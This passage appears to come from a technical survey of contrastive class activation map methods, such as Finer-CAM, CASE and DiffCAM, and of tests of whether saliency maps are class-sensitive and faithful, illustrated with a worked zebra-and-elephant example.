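$\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. When $\gamma = 0$, the method is ordinary Grad-CAM. By default, $\gamma$ is 0.6, and the method averages the weighted sums for three similar classes before applying the ReLU. The method needs no images of the similar classes, because the network's weights already contain what it has learned about them.

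With the zebra as the only rival in the example, a $\gamma$ of 0.6 gives

$$(12, 9, 0) - 0.6 \times (30, 0, 0) = (-6, 9, 0),$$

and a $\gamma$ of 1 gives (−18, 9, 0), the same as the max contrast. The peak moves from the zebra to the elephant once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.1. Above 0.4, the zebra's cell is negative, and after the ReLU the map is (0, 9, 0) whatever the exact value.

The choice of $\gamma$ matters more in a real picture. A small value leaves most of the object in the map, and a large one leaves only details. A value below 1 also loses the property Wang and Wang wanted from a contrast. With $\gamma = 0.6$, raising every class's weight for stripes by 1 changes the map from (−6, 9, 0) to (−3.6, 9, 0), because the subtraction removes only 60% of the change.

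As in Wang and Wang's method, the order of the steps matters. Finer-CAM subtracts the rival's channel weights before making the map. Subtracting finished Grad-CAM maps, which have already been through the ReLU, produced noisy results. Finer-CAM can do the same in Score-CAM by subtracting $\gamma$ times the rival's score for each masked image.

Tests that remove the brightest pixels usually follow only the target's probability. Zhang, Gu and colleagues point out that a shared feature does well on such tests, since removing it hurts the target along with its rivals. They propose the relative confidence drop:

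$$RD = (P_c - P_c^*) - (P_d - P_d^*),$$

where $d$ is the most similar class and the asterisk marks the probability after masking. If masking lowers the target from 0.6 to 0.4 and the rival from 0.3 to 0.1, the relative drop is 0. If it lowers the target from 0.6 to 0.4 but raises the rival from 0.3 to 0.5, the relative drop is 0.4.

On CUB-200, masking the top 5% of pixels gave a relative drop of 0.101 for Grad-CAM and 0.112 for Finer-CAM. The localisation score, which measures how much of the map lies inside the box around the bird, was 0.582 for Grad-CAM and 0.629 for Finer-CAM. The deletion score, which tracks the target's probability as more pixels are removed, was 0.024 for both. LayerCAM and Score-CAM also improved on the first two measures when the comparison was added.

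These figures come from a linear classifier on top of OpenCLIP ViT-B-16, which is a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network. It divides the picture into patches and mixes information between them. A second set of experiments with DINOv2, another transformer, mostly showed similar gains. The formula applies directly to a convolutional network with global average pooling, but the improvement may differ in size.

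The gains are also modest, and both measures are somewhat biased towards the method. On a dataset of 525 bird species, the relative drop rose from 0.174 to 0.198 when the contrast was the class the network ranked second. It rose to only 0.178 with the third class and did not change with the fourth. The default average over three classes scored 0.192. The paper acknowledges that comparing with the second class optimises the measure almost directly.

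The localisation score has a different weakness. According to *DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), this kind of score rewards maps that concentrate their values on a few pixels, and sharpening a map can raise it artificially. Contrasting classes tends to sharpen the map, which may account for part of the rise from 0.582 to 0.629.

Finer-CAM did not help with some images where Grad-CAM had highlighted large areas outside the object. The classifier had often misclassified these images. Finer-CAM also adds little when the target class does not resemble any other class, because there is hardly any shared evidence to subtract.

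### CASE and the sign of the overlap

Both methods so far subtract a fixed share of the rival's gradient. CASE, short for contrastive activation for class-sensitive explanations, works out how much to subtract from the angle between the two gradients. Williamson and colleagues count how often the network confuses each pair of classes on a validation set and take the classes most often confused with the target, usually three. If $g_u$ is the gradient of the target's logit and $\bar g$ is the average gradient of these rivals, CASE computes

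$$g_u^{\perp} = g_u - \frac{\langle g_u, \bar g\rangle}{\lVert \bar g\rVert^2 + \epsilon}\,\bar g.$$

This projection removes the part of the target's gradient that lies along the rivals' gradient and keeps the part at right angles to it. The small constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. CASE then multiplies the result by the feature maps, sums over the channels and applies a ReLU.

If the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, the projection leaves almost nothing. Williamson and colleagues checked for this on four convolutional networks and found no near-zero remainders in 4,774 maps. In their main experiment, CASE was the only method that gave clearly different maps for the two most probable classes on all four networks.

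The formula behaves unexpectedly when the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions. Their inner product $\langle g_u, \bar g\rangle$ is then negative, and subtracting a negative multiple of the rival's gradient means adding some of it to the target's. The following calculation is a consequence of the formula in the zebra and elephant example, and not a finding of Williamson and colleagues. With the zebra as the only rival, and leaving out constant factors:

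- inner product of (−1, 2, 1) and (2, −1, 1): −2 − 2 + 1 = −3
- squared length of the zebra's weights: 4 + 1 + 1 = 6
- new elephant weights: (−1, 2, 1) + 3/6 × (2, −1, 1) = (0, 1.5, 1.5)
- zebra cell: 0 × 6 + 1.5 × 0 + 1.5 × 18 = 27
- elephant cell: 0 × 0 + 1.5 × 3 + 1.5 × 3 = 9

The map is proportional to (27, 9, 0). The ratio of the zebra's cell to the elephant's was 4 to 3 without a contrast and is now 3 to 1. The projection has removed the stripes, which were the evidence against "elephant", and strengthened the body that both classes share. Adding the horse to the contrast hardly helps, because the map is then (26, 9, 0).

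CASE does better when shared features dominate the weights. Suppose the body channel has a weight of 10 for every class instead of 1. The probabilities stay the same, but the inner product is now 96 and the squared length is 105. The ordinary CAM for "elephant" is (174, 36, 0), while CASE gives (−1.5, 11.3, 0), which marks the elephant. So CASE can give very different maps for two networks that output identical probabilities. A logit difference with $\gamma = 1$ gives (−18, 9, 0) for both networks.

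In practice, choosing frequently confused classes probably makes a positive inner product more likely. In the fine-grained classifiers used for Finer-CAM, most pairs of classes had weights with little similarity, but each class usually had a few others with similar weights. A negative inner product is more likely when the rival class is chosen because it appears in the same picture, like the zebra. Skipping the projection whenever the inner product is negative would avoid the worst effects and leave the ordinary map of (12, 9, 0).

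### The gradient of a loss towards a rival

The contrasts above take the gradient of a modified score. Prabhushankar and colleagues instead take the gradient of the loss used to train the network. To answer "Why P, rather than Q?", they ask how the network would have to change to classify the picture as Q. They compute the cross-entropy loss as if Q were the correct label, find its gradient at the last convolutional layer, and average that gradient over each channel to get the channel weights, as in Grad-CAM.

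This turns out to be closely related to the weighted contrast. The loss is $J = -\ln P_Q$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla J = (1-P_Q)\Big(\sum_{s \ne Q} \alpha_s \nabla S_s - \nabla S_Q\Big).$$

Apart from its scale, the map is therefore the weighted contrast for Q with the signs reversed. For "Why zebra, rather than elephant?", it is (17.1, −8.6, 0), which marks the zebra. The class P appears in the formula only as one of the classes in the average, so "Why horse, rather than elephant?" would give the same map. The map is an answer to "Why not Q?", which matches the intended question only if P has most of the remaining probability.

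The formula may also explain why most contrasts for the bull mastiff gave similar maps. When the network is confident, the average in the formula is nearly the gradient for "bull mastiff". Subtracting the gradient for "golf ball" changes the map little, because features of a golf ball are hardly active in a photograph of a dog. Subtracting the gradient for "boxer" changes it more, because a boxer shares many active features with a bull mastiff.

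Prabhushankar and colleagues also set Q equal to P. The gradient is then the one that would train the network to raise the probability of P, its own prediction, and the map shows what keeps that probability below 1. In the bull mastiff photograph, the map highlighted the cat next to the dog. In the example, the map for "zebra" is (−0.89, 0.43, 0), which marks the elephant.

### Comparing a picture with other pictures

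DiffCAM compares the picture with a group of reference pictures instead of using the classifier's weights for the contrast. Li and colleagues explain why with the example of a student who fails a language test. The result depends mostly on writing, so a method based on the decision rule would attribute the failure to writing. But this student writes as well as the average student who passed, and reads much worse, so reading better explains what sets the student apart.

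DiffCAM first reduces every feature map to its mean, which gives one list of numbers per picture. If $z$ is the list for the picture in question, $\hat\mu$ is the average list for the reference group and $S_v$ is a matrix that describes how the group's lists vary, the channel weights are

$$w = S_v^{-1}(z - \hat\mu).$$

A channel gets a large weight if the image differs from the group in that channel and the group varies little there. The map is the weighted sum of the feature maps. Li and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of $S_v$ so that it can be inverted reliably.

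In the example, suppose the reference group contains only zebra photographs, with average channel means of 2 for stripes, 0 for trunk and 6 for body. The picture has means of 2, 1 and 7, so the difference is (0, 1, 1). If the channels are independent and have equal variance, the weights are (0, 1, 1) and the map is (18, 6, 0), which peaks on the zebra. The body response may well vary more between zebra photographs than the trunk response does. If its variance is nine times as large, the weights become (0, 1, 1/9) and the map becomes (2, 3.3, 0), which peaks on the elephant.

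For ImageNet, Li and colleagues used the 100 most similar class averages as the reference group. On 500 pictures with one outlined object each, DiffCAM's maps overlapped the object's box about as well as LayerCAM's. The overlap was 0.534 for DiffCAM and 0.535 for LayerCAM with ResNet-50, and 0.583 for both with Inception-v3. On chest X-rays with pneumonia, DiffCAM did better than Grad-CAM, with an average precision of 0.492 for the affected areas compared with 0.467.

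Because the weights don't depend on the classifier's output, DiffCAM works even with networks that have no classes. But it can mark a feature that doesn't affect the classifier's output. DiffCAM's map would stay the same even if the last layer gave the trunk a weight of zero for every class. The map shows how the network's features for this picture differ from those for others, and that difference may not explain the predicted class.

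### How the contrast class changes the question

What a DiffCAM map shows depends on the reference group. If the group is all other classes, the map shows what is unusual about the image as a whole, and if it is one rival class, the map shows why the image doesn't belong to that class. Using a set of handwritten digits, Li and colleagues compared badly written zeros, which a network had mostly classified as sixes, with other zeros. The maps highlighted breaks in the loop and extra strokes, which are plausible causes of the errors.

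A map of the difference between two logits also depends on the class chosen for comparison. Finer-CAM shows this with a picture of an Andean siskin, a yellow bird, contrasted with three similar species. Without a contrast, Grad-CAM marked the yellow neck and chest. The map marked the wing when the siskin was contrasted with the Patagonian sierra finch, the head with the canary, and the back with the bananaquit. Averaging the three maps gives a fuller picture of what is distinctive about the siskin, but the average no longer shows what separates it from any one of those species.

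In the zebra and elephant picture, subtracting the horse map from the elephant map gives (0, 9, 0), while subtracting the zebra map gives (−18, 9, 0). Both results are positive at the elephant, but only the second is nonzero at the zebra. Stripes and a large body each have the same weight for "elephant" as for "horse", so the zebra's cell doesn't help distinguish those two classes. When "elephant" is compared with "zebra", that cell is the strongest evidence in the picture, and it favors "zebra".

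The methods also differ in which classes they contrast with the target. The softmax weights depend on the picture, so if a zebra stands next to the elephant and the network gives "zebra" a high probability, that class gets most of the weight. CASE uses the same frequently confused classes for every picture of a given class, and Finer-CAM uses classes similar to the target. In a network trained on ImageNet, the classes closest to "African elephant" are likely to be "Indian elephant" and "tusker". Subtracting their logits would remove most of the trunk from the map, as well as the large body that the elephants share with the zebra, and might leave only the ears. Someone who wants to know why the network answered "zebra" needs a contrast with "zebra", which an automatic search for similar classes would probably never suggest.

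## Testing whether the map follows the class

The class activation maps for "zebra" and "elephant" in the example are (30, 0, 0) and (12, 9, 0). They change with the class, but both peak on the zebra. A faulty program that swapped the two animals would produce maps that change completely with the class but mark the wrong animal each time. Researchers therefore need one test for whether a map changes with the class and another for whether it marks the right object. The masking test that Iwana and colleagues ran for the second most probable class partly combines the two, because covering the wrong object tends to raise the target's probability.

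### Overlap between the maps for the top two classes

Williamson and colleagues tested only whether the map changes with the class. For each of four convolutional networks, they sampled 1,000 ImageNet validation pictures and kept those that the network classified correctly. They computed one map for the most probable class and one for the second most probable, took the top 5% of pixels in each, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. They then ran a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the sign and rank of each picture's distance from 50% overlap. They counted a method as class-sensitive if they could reject, at p < 0.05, the null hypothesis that the median overlap is at least 50%.

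In a 224 by 224 pixel image, the top 5% is about 2,500 pixels, the area of about two and a half cells in a 7 by 7 map. With maps this coarse, the test mostly compares where the two maps peak.

The table shows where the median overlap was significantly below 50%. The networks are ConvNeXt-Large, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and DenseNet-201, for which Williamson and colleagues tried two layers.

| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, last normalisation |
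|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Grad-CAM++ | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Ablation-CAM | no | no | no | yes | no |
| LayerCAM | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Score-CAM | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| CASE | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

CASE, the method proposed in the same paper, removes the part of the target class's gradient that it shares with classes often confused with it. CASE was the only method to pass in every setting tested. Changing the number of confused classes from one to ten made little difference.

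DenseNet's last convolution is an apparent exception, because every method passed there. Williamson and colleagues retrained the network five times on CIFAR-100, and all the methods passed each time. They attribute this to sparse, selective features, because fewer than 20 of the layer's channels were active for an average class, compared with several hundred in the other networks. But in DenseNet-201 this layer produces only 32 channels, so 20 is not a small share. The network joins these 32 to 1,888 channels from earlier layers, and the classifier uses all 1,920, so a map from the last convolution leaves out more than 98% of the channels behind the decision. Grad-CAM failed at the normalisation layer, which includes all 1,920 channels, and it also failed on the other three networks.

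### What a pass or a failure means

Failing to reject the hypothesis does not prove that the median overlap is 50% or more, let alone that the maps are the same. For Grad-CAM on ResNet and VGG, however, the p-values round to 1, which happens in a one-sided test when most of the overlaps are above 50%. On ConvNeXt, the p-value is 0.87, which is compatible with a median close to 50%. The evidence for a large overlap is therefore good on ResNet and VGG but weak on ConvNeXt.

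Even a large overlap may be correct. The two most probable classes are often similar breeds or two names for the same object, so much of the evidence for both is in the same place. The zebra and elephant maps also share their highest cell because of the zebra's body. Grad-CAM would fail the test on this picture even though it correctly shows what raises each logit.

A method that returned fresh noise for each class would pass this test, because two random choices of 5% of the pixels overlap by only 5% on average. A method that subtracts one of the two logits from the other would also pass on any network, because its two maps are the same with the signs reversed. CASE does not subtract in exactly this way, but the classes whose gradients it removes often include the runner-up, which probably reduces the overlap between the two maps. Its success therefore confirms that the contrast has an effect,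 but not that CASE selects the right pixels.

However, the projection does not guarantee that CASE passes the test. If "zebra" and "elephant" are each other's only rival in the example, CASE gives maps proportional to (36, 4.5, 0) and (27, 9, 0). Both peak on the zebra, so CASE would fail its own test on this picture.

Blank maps also complicate the test and may explain some of Score-CAM's passes. Williamson and colleagues note that Score-CAM often produced identical or absent maps for the two classes, although it passed on three of the four networks. A map that is zero everywhere has no top 5%, so whichever pixels a program picks from it are unlikely to match those of a nonzero map.

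*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) describes the same problem with another measure, the average distance between the maps for two classes. Deep Taylor decomposition, which uses the z-plus rule, gave almost identical maps for some pairs of classes, with a distance of zero. In other pairs, one class had a negative logit and its map was entirely zero, which made the distance large. Averaging over such pairs can make a method look sensitive to the class even though its maps differ only when one of them is entirely zero.

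### Whether the class-specific pixels matter

Since noise would pass the overlap test, Williamson and colleagues also removed the 5% of pixels ranked highest for the correct class and measured how much that class's probability fell. CASE mostly performed about as well as the other methods. On ResNet, the average drop was 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, and no method differed significantly from CASE on ResNet or DenseNet. On ConvNeXt, the drop was 0.205 for CASE, significantly more than for Ablation-CAM (0.170) and LayerCAM (0.169).

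On VGG, CASE did worse than two other methods, with a drop of 0.132 compared with 0.154 for LayerCAM and 0.147 for Score-CAM. The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE, but the drop for Grad-CAM++ in its table is 0.102, significantly smaller than CASE's.

The drops varied a lot between pictures, with standard deviations of about 0.25, so the test could easily miss small differences between methods. Williamson and colleagues suggest that CASE was outperformed on VGG because removing strong features that several classes share can hurt the prediction more than removing the features that set the class apart. This is plausible, and it means the measure cannot confirm class-specificity. It shows only that the pixels CASE selects are about as important to the network as those the older methods select.

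### The most and least likely classes

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, earlier chose an easier pair of classes. For 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class, they compared VGG16's map for the most probable class with its map for the least probable one. For one picture, these classes were a Welsh corgi and a black widow spider. They measured the rank correlation between the two maps, which is 1 if the pixels rank in the same order in both. The least probable class is almost certainly absent from the picture, so they expected its map to be uninformative and the correlation to be close to zero.

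Guided backpropagation and plain Excitation Backprop had correlations close to 1 at every layer tested. Contrastive Excitation Backprop had the correlations closest to zero. Grad-CAM and the gradient multiplied by the activations had negative correlations, so their maps for the least probable class tended to be low where their maps for the top class were high.

A correlation of zero may not be the right target. A network gives a class its lowest logit when the active features count against it, so a map that keeps negative evidence should be most negative on the main object. Choosing the least probable class therefore favours a negative correlation, even for a perfectly accurate map. A correlation near 1 is a clearer sign of a problem in a network with 1,000 classes, but it can be legitimate. In the example, the maps for "zebra" and "horse" are (30, 0, 0) and (12, 0, 0), and their correlation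 is exactly 1 because the body channel supports both classes.

*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) repeats the comparison on two datasets and two networks, using an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation. Guided backpropagation again did worst, producing nearly the same map for "cat" and "bed". Grad-CAM, RISE and occlusion had correlations near or below zero.

Grad-CAM therefore does well in these two studies and badly in the overlap test, which may be because the tests compare different pairs of classes. A corgi and a spider share few features, while the two most probable classes usually share many, and Grad-CAM highlights shared features in both maps. Guided backpropagation gives almost the same map even for a corgi and a spider, which suggests a fault in the method and not just shared features.

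Rebuffi and colleagues also weakened the correlation for nearly every method. Before computing a map, they took one small training step to make the network favour the chosen class. The map for the least probable class then looked more random. But randomness alone lowers the correlation, so a lower value does not show that the map for the class of interest has improved.

### Later runs of the Pointing Game

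The Pointing Game tests location directly. A map scores a hit if its highest point falls on an object of the target class. In 2019, Fong and colleagues released TorchRay, a code library that runs the game and many saliency methods, which made it easier to compare methods under the same conditions. Rebuffi and colleagues used it on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images, and the table shows the percentage of hits. The difficult images, defined as in the original 2016 game, contain small target objects and at least one other class.

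| Method | VGG16, all | VGG16, difficult | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.6 | 42.4 | 69.6 | 42.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.8 | 53.0 | 82.3 | 67.9 |
| Gradient | 86.6 | 66.4 | 83.9 | 70.3 |
| Excitation Backprop, plain | 77.5 | 57.8 | 84.5 | 71.5 |
| Excitation Backprop, contrastive | 82.1 | 67.0 | 90.7 | 82.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 74.0 | 90.3 | 82.3 |
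| Gradient times activation | 86.4 | 74.5 | 90.2 | 81.9 |

These figures are for each method's best layer, which was chosen on the same pictures used for scoring, so they are slightly inflated. They reproduce the main result from 2016. On the difficult pictures, contrast added 9.2 percentage points to Excitation Backprop with VGG16 and 10.7 with ResNet-50, and the contrastive score with VGG16 was close to the original 66.8%.

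However, Grad-CAM, which uses no contrast, matched the contrastive method on ResNet-50 and clearly beat it on VGG16. This seems to conflict with the zebra and elephant example, in which Grad-CAM peaks on the wrong animal, probably because the networks differ. The body channel does no harm in a softmax classifier, but the networks in the Pointing Game usually have a separate yes-or-no output for each class. In those networks, a large zebra would trigger the elephant output, so training should reduce the body channel's weight. Good Pointing Game scores on these networks therefore don't guarantee that Grad-CAM will separate the classes of an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

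The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of method. At most layers of ResNet-50, Grad-CAM did worse than always pointing to the centre, and it did well only at the last convolutional layer. Combining gradient-times-activation maps from several layers gave the highest scores on the difficult pictures, 77.4% with VGG16 and 83.8% with ResNet-50.

Differences of about one point between methods mean little. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019), which also uses TorchRay, reports 77.3% for extremal masks with VGG16 on the difficult pictures. That is 1.2 points higher than Fong and colleagues reported for the same method, and a larger gap than they found between extremal masks and RISE.

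### Centre bias and large boxes

Photographers tend to centre their subject and make it large. A map that favours the centre for any reason, such as how the network handles image edges, will therefore score well even if it doesn't follow the class.

The problem is worse on ImageNet. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran the Pointing Game on 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which people had outlined the objects. The boxes around these objects covered 59% of the picture on average, and a random point scored 0.61. With ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored at least 0.92, and Grad-CAM scored 0.98. The test can no longer rank the methods when so many score close to the maximum.

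They therefore also measured the fraction of each map's total value that lay inside the exact outline of the object. Grad-CAM scored 0.58 on ResNet-50, the same as VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the picture. A uniform map would have scored 0.18. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the high Pointing Game scores largely reflected the size of the boxes. But the new measure replaces both the box with an outline and the highest point with the whole map. A coarse map centred exactly on an animal will extend beyond its outline, so a score of 0.58 does not mean that Grad-CAM's peak was often in the wrong place.

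Neither version tests class discrimination very well, because the target was always the predicted class and most of the pictures have one main object.

### Grids of different pictures

Another way to remove the centre bias is to join several pictures into a grid. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used grids of two by two ImageNet pictures from four different classes. For each class, they measured the share of the map's positive values that fell in the right picture:

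$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)},$$

where $x_i$ is the picture of the target class and $A^+(p)$ is the positive value at pixel $p$. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one 0.25. Nobody has to draw boxes, and a map that favours the middle of the grid gains nothing. Because the whole picture counts as the target, a map also loses nothing by marking the background that a network associates with an object.

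If the three cells of the zebra and elephant example were three such pictures, the chance level would be 1/3. CAM's elephant map, (12, 9, 0), would score 9/21, or 0.43, which is above chance even though the map peaks on the zebra. The same map would count as a miss in the Pointing Game. The elephant map from plain Excitation Backprop would score 1/3, and the maps that contrast "elephant" with "zebra" would score 1.

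Rao and colleagues made 2,000 maps per method, using VGG11 and ResNet18. The gradient methods put almost as much positive value in the wrong pictures as in the right one when computed at the pixels. Grad-CAM localised well at the last convolutional layer, but at the pixels its median score was below the 0.25 that a uniform map would get. When they applied all the methods to the last convolutional layer, the gradient times the activation did about as well as Grad-CAM. Comparing Grad-CAM at its usual layer with a gradient map at the pixels therefore doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of how much of the network it explains.

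Much of the gap also came from noise. Integrated Gradients adds up the pixel gradients as a blank image gradually turns into the real one. After Rao and colleagues blurred its maps heavily, it scored slightly higher on VGG11 than Grad-CAM applied at the last layer. The two methods also became more likely to succeed and fail on the same grids, with the rank correlation between their scores rising from 0.34 to 0.80 on VGG11 and from 0.18 to 0.63 on ResNet18. The pixel-level maps therefore contained class information that pixel-to-pixel noise had hidden.

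More recent work uses the same test and reaches the same main finding. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Grad-CAM has the highest grid score on ResNet18 at the last layer, while LRP has the highest at the input pixels. *How to Probe* (2025) holds the explanation method fixed and uses 500 three-by-three grids of pictures to compare networks trained differently. A grid score depends on both the network and the explanation method, so a low score may reflect the features the network has learned.

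### When a faithful map points elsewhere

A map can miss the object because the network uses something else in the image, as when the map for "father" fell on a child. Grids solve this problem when the other evidence is in the object's background, but not when it is in another picture. In one of Rao and colleagues' grids, two of the four pictures showed dogs of different breeds. Covering the second dog lowered the score for the first dog's breed, so a faithful map for that breed had to mark both dogs.

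They had tried to prevent this by using only pictures that the network classified with a probability of at least 0.99. The zebra and elephant network shows why that is not enough. With only the zebra's cell visible, the logits are 10, 4 and 4, so "zebra" has a probability of 0.995. The picture would pass the filter, yet it still contributes 4 to the elephant logit. A high probability means the evidence for one class far outweighs the evidence for the others, but the picture may still support them.

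In a version of the test called DiFull, Rao and colleagues stop the other pictures from affecting the target's score by passing each picture through the convolutional layers separately and giving each its own classifier. Any value that a map puts on the other pictures must then be wrong. The researchers also put the same class in two opposite corners to see whether a method marks the class wherever it appears or only where the network used it.

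Grad-CAM marked both corners. The gradient is nonzero only in the connected picture, but Grad-CAM averages it over the grid and applies the same channel weights to all four pictures. HiResCAM was designed to correct this fault. LayerCAM, which weights each cell separately, did not have the problem, and the pure gradient methods scored almost perfectly.

These methods succeed on DiFull because the gradients for the disconnected pictures are zero, so their success doesn't show that they can tell classes apart when all the pictures are connected. On the ordinary grid, the same methods did poorly when their maps were computed at the pixels. As Rao and colleagues point out, DiFull also cannot test whether a map marks the right places within the connected picture.

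### Naming the class from the map

The tests so far compare maps with each other or with an object's position. In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues instead asked 43 online workers which of two classes each map showed. They used 90 image-class pairs from PASCAL VOC, all from images with exactly two annotated classes, so guessing would be right half the time. Each map received nine answers.

The answers were correct 44.4% of the time with guided backpropagation and 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM. Adding Grad-CAM to deconvolution raised its score from 53.3% to just over 60%. The detailed map was the same with and without Grad-CAM, so the improvement must come from the coarse map.

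But 61.2% is only about 11 points above guessing. The workers also saw recognisable outlines of the objects, so they could answer by naming whichever animal or vehicle was most visible. The map therefore only had to show one object more clearly than the other, and the study could not test whether the lines within that object were specific to its class. It also did not test the plain Grad-CAM heatmap that most people use today.

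### Choosing between four maps

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) set a harder task with the plain heatmap. Participants saw a picture with Grad-CAM maps for four classes and had to choose the map for the correct class. The four were the network's most probable classes, except that the true class replaced the fourth if it was not already among them. The researchers hid the class names so that participants could not simply recognise the object and pick its name. Each study recruited 50 participants online, and random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

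The table shows the percentage of right answers. In a second task, participants had to choose the class that the network had predicted, whether or not the prediction was correct.

| Pictures | Network was | Chose the correct class | Chose the network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | right | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| Birds (CUB-200) | wrong | 26.4 | 53.6 |
| ImageNet | right | 51.2 | 48.0 |
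| ImageNet | wrong | 30.0 | 35.6 |

If Grad-CAM had given the same map for every class, all these scores would have been about 25%. The 71.2% for birds is therefore good evidence that the maps differed in a way people could see, even between similar species. The lower score on ImageNet suggests that the maps differed less there, or that the differences were harder to interpret. The ImageNet score fell slightly, from 51.2% to 49.2%, when people were shown the true class of each picture. Kim and colleagues suggest that the class name may have led people to prefer the map that fitted the object best.

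When the network misclassified a bird, people could hardly ever find the correct class, but they found the class the network had chosen more than half of the time. This is roughly what a faithful map should produce. It shows the network's evidence for a class, so when that evidence is misleading, the map for the wrong class should look more convincing. The near-chance score for the correct class is a serious limitation for catching errors with these maps, but it does not suggest that the maps ignore the class.

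People tended to be convinced by a single map. In another study, participants saw one prediction with its Grad-CAM map and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 72.4% of the correct bird predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, they accepted 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones. Maps for several classes shown side by side were more informative, at least when the network was right.

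Kim and colleagues also compared people's answers with three automatic measures of localisation, including the Pointing Game. They found almost no correlation between how well a map located the object and people's confidence in the prediction, and no meaningful relationship between localisation and people's choices among four maps. In a picture of a single bird, the maps for four species can all peak on the bird and score the same in the Pointing Game, even if one marks the beak and another the wing.

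## Testing faithfulness by removing and restoring pixels

Changing the image can distinguish between two maps that both peak inside the same box. If the network recognises a bird by its beak, hiding the beak should lower the score more than hiding the wing. Faithfulness tests remove or restore pixels in the order the map ranks them and record how the score changes. These tests don't require people to outline objects. They also don't penalise a map for marking the road behind a car if the network uses the road to recognise cars. Petsiuk and colleagues gave this as one reason for such tests in 2018.

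### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two curves. For deletion, they set pixels to zero in equal steps, starting with those the map ranks highest, and record the class probability after each step. If $x^{(i)}$ is the picture after step $i$ of $n$, the score is the area under the curve:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P_c(x^{(i-1)}) + P_c(x^{(i)})}{2}.$$

A smaller area is better because removing the right pixels should make the probability fall early. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. It uses the same formula, but a larger area is better.

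The following invented numbers show the probability of a class as pixels are removed in steps of 20%, first in the order given by a saliency map and then in random order.

| Share removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the map | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Random order | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |

The area for the map is 0.2 × (0.90/2 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0/2) = 0.24. The random order gives 0.37, so the map is better than chance by 0.13.

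On ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE has an advantage here because it builds its map from the model's probabilities for pictures with some pixels set to zero, which deletion also measures. Petsiuk and colleagues did not include a random pixel order, so it is hard to tell what an uninformative map would have scored on either test.

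The kind of map that scores best also differs between the two curves. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) presents a masking method with an adjustable grid and tests it with MobileNetV2 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Sharper maps gave better deletion scores, while more spread-out maps gave better insertion scores. The paper treats deletion as the better measure because its first steps stay close to the real picture, whereas insertion in these tests started from a black image.

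### Average drop and faithfulness correlation

Chattopadhay and colleagues introduced two other measures with Grad-CAM++ in 2018. They keep the highlighted part of the picture, usually by multiplying the picture by its map, and compare the class probability before and after. If $P_i$ is the probability for picture $i$ and $O_i$ the probability after masking, then over $N$ pictures

$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max(0,\, P_i - O_i)}{P_i}, \qquad \text{increase in confidence} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[O_i > P_i].$$

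A lower average drop and a higher increase in confidence are better. If masking lowers the class probability from 0.8 to 0.6 for one picture and raises it from 0.5 to 0.7 for another, the drops are 25% and 0%, so the average drop is 12.5%. The probability rose for one of the two pictures, so the increase in confidence is 50%. The uniformly bright map gets a perfect average drop but an increase in confidence of 0%, which is a good reason to report both.

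Faithfulness correlation uses the values of the map as well as their order. The experimenter removes many random sets of pixels $S$ and correlates the total map value in each set with the fall in the score:

$$\text{FC} = \operatorname{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{j \in S} L^c_j,\; f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus S})\Big).$$

The best possible value is 1. In the zebra and elephant example, removing the three cells one at a time lowers the elephant logit by 4, 3 and 0. The CAM for "elephant" is (12, 9, 0), so the correlation is 1 and the map is perfectly faithful to the logit. If the experimenter uses the probability instead, the falls are −0.862, 0.045 and 0, so the correlation is −0.66 and the same map is misleading about the probability.

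### Missing evidence or a damaged picture

As with the masking methods, a fall in the score may reflect damage to the picture rather than the loss of evidence. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the mean colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the pictures was still there.

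Their remedy was to retrain the network after removing the pixels, a procedure they called ROAR, for remove and retrain:

1. Compute a map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of pixels in each picture with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the modified training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the modified test pictures. Lower accuracy counts in favour of the method.

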